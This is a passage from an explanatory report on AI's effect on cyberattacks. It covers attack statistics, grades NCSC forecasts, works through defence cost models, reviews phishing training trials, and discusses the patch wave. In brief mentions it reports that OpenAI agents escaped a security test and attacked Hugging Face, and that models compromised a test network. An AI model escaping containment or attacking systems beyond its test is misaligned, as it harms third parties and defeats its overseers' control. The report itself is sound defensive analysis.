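| IBM | The organisation reports an AI-generated attack | Surveyed organisations with a breach | Over 25% | Security services |
| CrowdStrike's figure, from Palmer | CrowdStrike classed the attack as AI-enabled | None, as it is a growth rate | +89% | Security software |
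| Darktrace | The email has more than 1,000 characters | Malicious emails observed in 2025 | 33% | Security software |
| Barracuda and Columbia | A tested detector flags the text | Business email compromise caught in April 2025 | 14% | Email protection |

The figures depend most on the definition used. Excluding the victim's own AI halves Semperis' figure, and counting only FunkSec lowers the MIT paper's from 80.83% to 2.6%. Commercial interest can't explain the spread, because the lowest figure also comes from research with a company that sells protection. It probably has more influence on which figure goes in the headline. Semperis could have led with 40%, and IBM could have led its UK announcement with the fall in the average cost of a British breach from £3.29 million to £3.13 million.

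None of the figures measures AI's effect on attacks. Bengio and colleagues note that incident reports and threat intelligence, the main evidence of attackers' AI use, rarely allow confident attribution to AI. In 2025, for example, ransomware gangs named many more victims, but investigators confirmed AI's role in only a few cases.

### How the NCSC states its confidence

The NCSC published forecasts in January 2024 and May 2025. Both use a fixed vocabulary that British intelligence analysts share, so that a reader can translate each phrase into a probability.

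| Phrase | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

The vocabulary makes the forecasts easier to grade than most, but only if they also specify what should happen and by when.

### The forecast of January 2024

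In January 2024, the NCSC forecast in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyberattacks over the next two years.

The number of ransomware victims named by gangs did grow by 58% in 2025, according to TechNadu's *Ransomware Attacks Surged 58% in 2025, New Report Finds*. But the forecast was about what AI would cause, and there were other reasons for growth. According to ISACA's *AI-Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups*, white-label services, which let newcomers run another gang's ransomware under their own name, probably contributed to the growing number of groups. The incident response company S-RM dealt with 67 ransomware groups in 2025, up from 58 the year before, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). Renting ready-made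 ransomware could produce that increase without AI.

The NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate that threat actors have been able to effectively harness AI". By that test, any increase would confirm the forecast, whatever the cause. The agency's own counts of serious incidents rose and then fell, which by the same test would mean that attackers became able to use AI effectively and then lost that ability. Nobody can show that the main forecast was right, though it may well have been.

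The NCSC was more specific about who would benefit. It rated the uplift for three kinds of attacker at each stage of an attack. The ratings, from lowest to highest, were "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers and criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
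| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing, other deception and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Lateral movement | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The second row broadly fits the results of the phishing trials. The ratings for lateral movement fit later events least well. In the summer of 2025 an extortionist used Claude to help spread through victims' networks, and in early 2026 the low-skilled FortiGate attacker reached the main password database in several organisations. The second case came right at the end of the forecast period, so "no uplift" was a good description for most of that period.

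The NCSC expected advanced uses to stay rare because it thought they were highly likely to be restricted to attackers with expertise, resources and good training data. It also thought AI could produce malware able to evade detection only if someone trained it on quality exploit data. Training data turned out not to be the obstacle, because general-purpose models became good enough at programming that attackers could use them instead of training their own. VoidLink's developer used a commercial coding program, and the state-backed group GTG-1002 used Claude Code. Neither is known to have trained a model.

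The agency had partly allowed for this. It assumed no major breakthrough in AI and saw a realistic possibility that expertise and data would matter less as better models spread. It also thought the more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025, and the public record supports that judgement.

### The forecast of May 2025

NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* contains more detailed predictions. The period they cover isn't over, so any verdict on them is provisional.

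| Forecast | Stated likelihood | Evidence by early December 2026 | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI increases volume and impact by improving existing methods, not creating new ones | Highly likely | Attack frameworks such as ARTEX exploit familiar weaknesses | Right about methods, unproven for total volume |
| AI shortens the time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation | Almost certain | Exploit_agent and BlueMoon turned fixes into exploits | Probably right |
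| Finding and exploiting flaws becomes the most significant use of AI | Highly likely | Strong in tests and in a few cases, mixed in victim surveys | Leaning right |
| AI tools give more attackers the ability to break in | Highly likely | Anyone could download ARTEX from the summer of 2026 | Right |
| Fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish | Unlikely | Exploit_agent ran every stage without a person | Depends on the word "advanced" |

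The first forecast has held up well, and the NCSC's own account of the AI-assisted attacks that autumn supports it. However, Sophos thinks entirely new types of attack may become more common as models improve. On volume, *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026) reports that ransomware activity reached new highs between July and September. That fits the forecast, but as with the 58% rise, AI may not be the cause.

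Surveys and breach records differ on whether exploited software flaws are starting a larger share of attacks. Sophos (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had been hit by ransomware. Exploited flaws started 18% of the attacks, down 14 percentage points from a year earlier, while malicious email and phishing together started half. In Verizon's data, exploits started a growing share of breaches. Verizon counts breaches of all kinds and Sophos only ransomware, so both could be right. Sophos also relied on victims' beliefs about how attackers got in, and victims can more easily blame a forgotten email than a flaw they never noticed.

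The NCSC predicted where AI would make the most difference, not which entry method would become most common, so neither trend refutes its forecast. AI could transform the search for flaws even if most gangs continue to gain entry by email.

The prediction about full automation is the hardest to judge. The NCSC said skilled people would need to stay involved, and exploit_agent operated without them. But it left conspicuous traces and attacked computers that lacked available updates, so the NCSC could reasonably call it automated but not advanced. OpenAI's models did more advanced work when they took over AISI's hardest test network, but that was not a real attack.

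A common way to grade a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and one that gives every event a 50% chance scores 0.25. If "unlikely" means 30%, the NCSC scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if exploit_agent counts as an advanced attack, and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it doesn't and no other attack qualifies in time. Even a score of 0.49 would not prove that the NCSC was badly calibrated, because about three in ten events with a 30% probability should happen.

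## What each answer implies for defence

Few organisations can afford every security measure. The best one to buy first can depend on whether AI increases the number of routine attacks or makes advanced attacks more successful.

In a hypothetical example, an organisation faces 1,000 routine attacks a year. Of these, 0.2% succeed and cost $50,000 each, for an expected annual loss of $100,000. It also faces one advanced attack a year, which has a 10% chance of succeeding and would cost $2 million, for an expected annual loss of $200,000. The organisation can choose between two security controls that cost the same. Control A cuts routine losses by 80% and advanced losses by 20%, while control B cuts routine losses by 30% and advanced losses by 50%.

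| Situation | Routine losses | Advanced losses | A saves | B saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100,000 | $200,000 | $120,000 | $130,000 |
| AI triples the number of routine attacks | $300,000 | $200,000 | $280,000 | $190,000 |
| AI doubles the success rate of advanced attacks | $100,000 | $400,000 | $160,000 | $230,000 |
| AI does both | $300,000 | $400,000 | $320,000 | $290,000 |

If R stands for routine losses and V for advanced losses, control A saves more when

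0.8R + 0.2V > 0.3R + 0.5V

which simplifies to R > 0.6V. The choice therefore depends on losses, not on the number of attempts. If routine attacks triple but their success rate falls by two thirds, routine losses stay at $100,000 and B remains slightly better.

Attack speed can also change the choice. Suppose B consists of people who respond to alerts, and faster attacks halve its effect. When AI doubles the success rate of advanced attacks, B saves $115,000, less than A's $160,000, even though advanced attacks cause most of the losses.

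### Measures against more attacks

A defence against large numbers of attacks has to take little effort per attack, so it should work without a person examining each one. Phishing-resistant login, such as a passkey, does this well. The user's phone or computer holds a secret key for each website. At login, the website sends a random number, and the device signs it with the key for that web address. The device never sends the key, and it has no key for a fake site at a different address, so the fake site gets nothing useful. The same site could collect a password, or pass on a one-time code before it expires.

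This check works the same way however convincing the email is, so passkeys protect against tailored phishing as well as bulk phishing. They don't stop an employee from opening an infected attachment, as happened in the Irish health service, or from paying a fake invoice. Malware on the user's computer can also steal the session after a genuine login.

Another measure is to leave fewer systems open to the internet. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed studies of how well security measures work. Attack surface management, which means finding and reducing what an outsider can reach, consistently came first, and prompt patching came second. The review predates today's hacking agents. Many studies of this kind also compare organisations that differ in other ways. For example, a company that keeps track of its servers is probably careful about other things too.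 There is still reason to expect the result to hold, because an agent that can try every known weakness on a server for a few dollars must first be able to reach that server.

The NCSC gave similar advice on 1 December 2026, in response to AI models taking over the Zero Energy test network. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC told organisations to disconnect anything that does not need internet access, and to move many other systems behind a login service or a corporate VPN, an encrypted connection that users log in to first. If an exposed system is too old to patch or monitor, the owner should plan to replace or remove it, and meanwhile assume that someone may already have broken in. A VPN reduces the risk but also concentrates it in the VPN device, which itself faces the internet. The FortiGate attacker broke into devices of roughly this kind.

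Secure defaults would have made those break-ins harder. If a manufacturer ships a device with remote administration switched off and a second login step switched on, even owners who never read a security guide get the protection.

Some attacks will still get through, and somebody has to find them. UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, receives some 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them at its gateway. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) calculates that even a 99.9% success rate could let through about 15,000 potentially malicious emails. If the number of bad emails tripled, the filter would have to catch about 99.97% of them to keep that figure the same.

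Automated triage, in which software ranks alerts so that people see the most suspicious first, helps when staff can't keep up. Suppose a team can check 200 alerts a day, and AI-assisted attackers raise the daily number from 200 to 600, of which six are real intrusions. The team would find two of the six on average by checking alerts at random, but five if the software ranked five of them in the top 200. Employees can also supply some of the alerts. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study of about 14,000 employees at one company, found that staff reports of suspicious emails worked as a shared detection system and created little extra work.

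### The phishing training trial

Many organisations respond to phishing by training staff to recognise it. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested such training on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health in 2023. The hospital system randomly assigned staff to five groups and sent each person one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, either static or interactive, and either general or about the email they had just clicked on. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

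Training reduced the average click rate by 1.7 percentage points. Differences in content between some of the ten emails affected the rate far more.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

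A better email therefore helps the attacker more than training helps the defender. The attacker also often needs only one person to click. If an email goes to 20 people who each have a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is 88%. Lowering each person's chance to 8.3% reduces the overall chance to 82%.

More than half of the visits to the training pages lasted less than 10 seconds, and staff completed only 24% of the sessions. People who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of later clicking than those who had left one unfinished, but the exercise was voluntary, so those who finished may have been more careful to begin with. The hospital system's compulsory annual course didn't noticeably help either, since staff who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before.

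Training only the people who click would also be a mistake. In the first month 9.7% of staff clicked on a link, but by the eighth month 56% had done so at least once. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* analysed 17 simulated campaigns at a university, involving 19,341 employees. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not. After adjusting for lasting differences between employees, the researchers estimated that clicking and then seeing the training page made a person 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click next time. Training pages that explained how to report phishing, or appealed to emotion, could largely remove this effect.

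The San Diego trial covered one organisation and measured clicks, not stolen passwords or infected computers. Its emails came from a template library, so it did not test whether training helps against messages that AI has tailored to the reader. But other large studies have also been discouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* found that this kind of training was ineffective and could even backfire, and *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reached a similarly negative conclusion in a study of 12,511 people at an American financial technology company.

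Ho and colleagues think that an organisation with a limited budget will probably get more from technical measures than from training. Examples include hardware login keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. They did not measure whether training makes staff report phishing faster. Faster reporting could still make training worth paying for, since one early report can protect everyone else who received the email.

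### Measures against better attacks

A more capable attacker may find a way in despite these measures. Faster patching closes some of these routes. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours, whereas the median time to a complete fix in Verizon's data was 43 days. Even instant patching would not have protected BlueMoon's first victims, because Chrome users had no update to install.

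Network segmentation limits what an attacker can do after getting in. The defender divides the network into sections and restricts which computers can connect across the boundaries, so that an attacker who infects one laptop can't go straight to the payroll system. Boundaries can also slow an attacker down. The fastest ARTEX intrusions reached privileged access in under three hours. If two extra boundaries each delayed the attacker by an hour, the same intrusion would take up to five hours, and a security team that needs four hours to respond could intervene before the attacker gained privileged access.

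Segmentation may achieve little if nobody responds to intrusions. Zero Energy was segmented too, but nobody was watching its alerts, and OpenAI's two Astra models got through in every completed run.

Behavioural detection gives the defender another chance to catch an attacker, because even one with a brand-new exploit may still do familiar things afterwards, such as copying passwords. Attackers can prepare for this by testing their malware against commercial security products, as the agents discovered by Sophos did. A decoy specific to one organisation is harder to rehearse against. For example, a defender can leave a fake administrator password in a file and raise an alarm if anyone uses it.

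Recovery reduces the loss from each successful attack, not the number of successful attacks, so it helps whatever the attacker's skill. The Irish health service took more than four months to recover even with the decryption key. Backups help only if the attacker can't reach them and staff have practised restoring from them. Backups also do nothing about stolen data, because an extortionist who threatens to publish medical records can still do so after the hospital has restored every computer.

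### The patch wave

AI can find flaws for defenders too, but every flaw they find creates work for whoever runs the software. On 1 May 2026 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates across all kinds of software. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports his explanation that decades of insecure and outdated code, known as technical debt, have left many hidden flaws, and that AI may quickly uncover what would once have taken years to find. Computer Weekly quotes him as expecting a "forced correction" in both open-source and commercial software.

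A wave of patches can leave an organisation worse off for a while. An organisation that can test and install 100 updates a month but receives 300 will have 1,200 waiting after six months, and attackers can study each one to work out the flaw it fixes. If only 15 of the 300 affect systems that face the internet, staff can install those at once and leave the rest for later. Whitehouse recommended this order, along with automatic updates where possible. Removing exposed systems also helps, because it shortens the urgent list.

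Automatic updates carry their own risk, because an update that breaks the company's VPN can stop work as effectively as an attack. An organisation can reduce this risk by updating a few computers first and checking that they still work, but the other computers remain exposed to attackers in the meantime.

### Keeping the strongest models from attackers

AI companies can delay the wave of attacks while software makers prepare. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public while software makers used it to find and fix flaws in their products. *Cyber roundup* (2026), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, gives two more examples from that summer. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of concerns about its ability to exploit flaws, and OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6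 to a small group of partners after the White House asked it to slow the release.

Restrictions of this kind give defenders months at best, because open models catch up. In July, AISI put the delay at four to seven months, and The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the institute sees the gap as time for defenders to prepare. If the delay is four months, or about 120 days, and customers take 43 days to install an update, as in Verizon's data, the software maker has only 77 days to find the flaw and release the fix. Even on that schedule, only about half of the customers will have installed the update when the open model arrives.

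Limited access also helps some defenders more than others. A large software company may get the restricted model, while a small hospital has to wait for that company's updates. Restricting the newest models also does not stop the routine attacks that criminals already run with cheap open models.

### Have the priorities changed?

Selena Larson of Proofpoint said in a November talk that AI makes it faster and easier to exploit weaknesses that defenders have long known about, and that "defense is going to remain the same", Coker reports. When the NCSC described the autumn's wave of AI-assisted attacks, it likewise wrote that best practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, according to Martin.

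Yet Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to benefit more than defenders for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) covers the September post in which he set out his reasons. An attacker's AI gets clear feedback, because an exploit either works or fails, and a failed attempt usually has few consequences for the attacker. A defender's AI often gets no clear sign of whether it has succeeded, and because it acts on systems the organisation needs, blocking the wrong connection can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to approve many of its actions, which causes delays that the attacker's AI avoids.

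The strongest call for change came in an open letter on 27 August 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among more than 100 signatories. In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated within months, and wrote that "status quo security won't be enough". They urged every organisation to treat its defences with the urgency of a live incident, fix the most dangerous weaknesses first and use AI to find them. Some of the signatories sell the AI they recommend. The day before the letter, OpenAI had also published its full report on a July incident in which its agents escaped from a security test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

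These positions are more compatible than they sound, because a weakness can stay the same while attackers find it much sooner. Suppose a company leaves a password in a public file and takes six months to notice. If attackers have a 1% chance of finding it each month, the risk over six months is about 6%. If AI agents raise the monthly chance to 30%, the risk is 88%. The remedy is still to remove the password, so Larson is right about what to do. But to bring the risk back to 6%, the company would have to remove it within about five days, so the signatories are right that the old routine no longer works. Chismon's point fits too, since the attacker's search is easy to automate and the company's response is not. The patch wave happens when software makers search their own products just as thoroughly.

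Many organisations may suffer an attack even if best practice would prevent nearly all of them. If an organisation has 1,000 accounts, devices and settings that an attacker could exploit, and gets each one right 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them are right at once is only 37%. A human attacker might give up before finding a mistake, but an AI agent can check them all.

There is still disagreement about what comes next. Larson and the NCSC's incident handlers were describing past attacks, while the signatories were making a forecast. The attacks investigators recognise are probably noisier and simpler than the rest. The Zero Energy test supports the signatories' side, because many recommended practices did not keep the newest models out. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC thought the latest models could possibly, perhaps likely, compromise some British company networks, especially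 those below its recommended standards, but did not take the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The NCSC expects open models to reach a comparable level during 2027.

If that happens, organisations will need to rely more on people who can respond to alerts in time, alongside prevention. The NCSC believes such attacks would probably be detectable, but the models completed Zero Energy in as little as five hours, so an attack that began after security staff left for the day could finish before they saw the alerts the next morning.

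### Organisations that cannot keep up

Keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five full-time employees, because a week has 168 hours and people take holidays. A firm with 20 staff can't do that, and it may not have anyone who can install an urgent update on a Sunday. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment. Some organisations chose cheap technology, but a charity or a village surgery may have had no money for anything better.

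A firm's weak security can also harm others. Attackers can use its email accounts to defraud customers, or its network connection to reach a larger company. Others therefore have a reason to help the firm improve its security, or to press it to do so. ICAEW reports that more than 60 organisations had signed Britain's voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge by the end of July 2026. They promised to make security a board responsibility, to register for the NCSC's free Early Warning service, and to take a risk-based approach to requiring suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate of basic security. The last promise gives some of the work to small suppliers, but NCSC-assured advisers offer them free consultations.

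Fixing a problem once at the manufacturer is often cheaper than leaving each customer to fix it. Suppose that 50,000 small customers each need two hours of a technician's time, at $50 an hour, to make a device safe. The total cost would be $5 million, and many customers would never have the work done. If the manufacturer could change the default settings for $1 million, customers would save money at the manufacturer's expense, so it may need a legal duty or pressure from large buyers before it acts. Small organisations can also rent email and file storage from a provider that has its own security team. That usually protects them better than running an old server themselves, but a single break-in at the provider can affect thousands of customers.

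Governments can stop some attacks before they reach anyone. The British government is developing Cyber Shield, a national system of defensive AI agents. According to Futurescot, "red" agents would search for weaknesses and "blue" agents would detect and contain break-ins as they happened. A shared system could give a small council round-the-clock protection it could not afford alone. But a mistaken action by an agent could disrupt many organisations at once, and Chismon wrote that nobody yet knows how to make such autonomous actions safe enough. Chismon advised organisations to start with low-risk uses, such as using AI to summarise reports about new threats, and to keep improving their security in the traditional way.

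The signatories of the August letter want governments and AI companies to pay for more of this, especially at hospitals, water utilities and local authorities. They proposed funding, access to capable models and hands-on help installing fixes. However, TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* reports that they set no deadlines, binding requirements or funding amounts.
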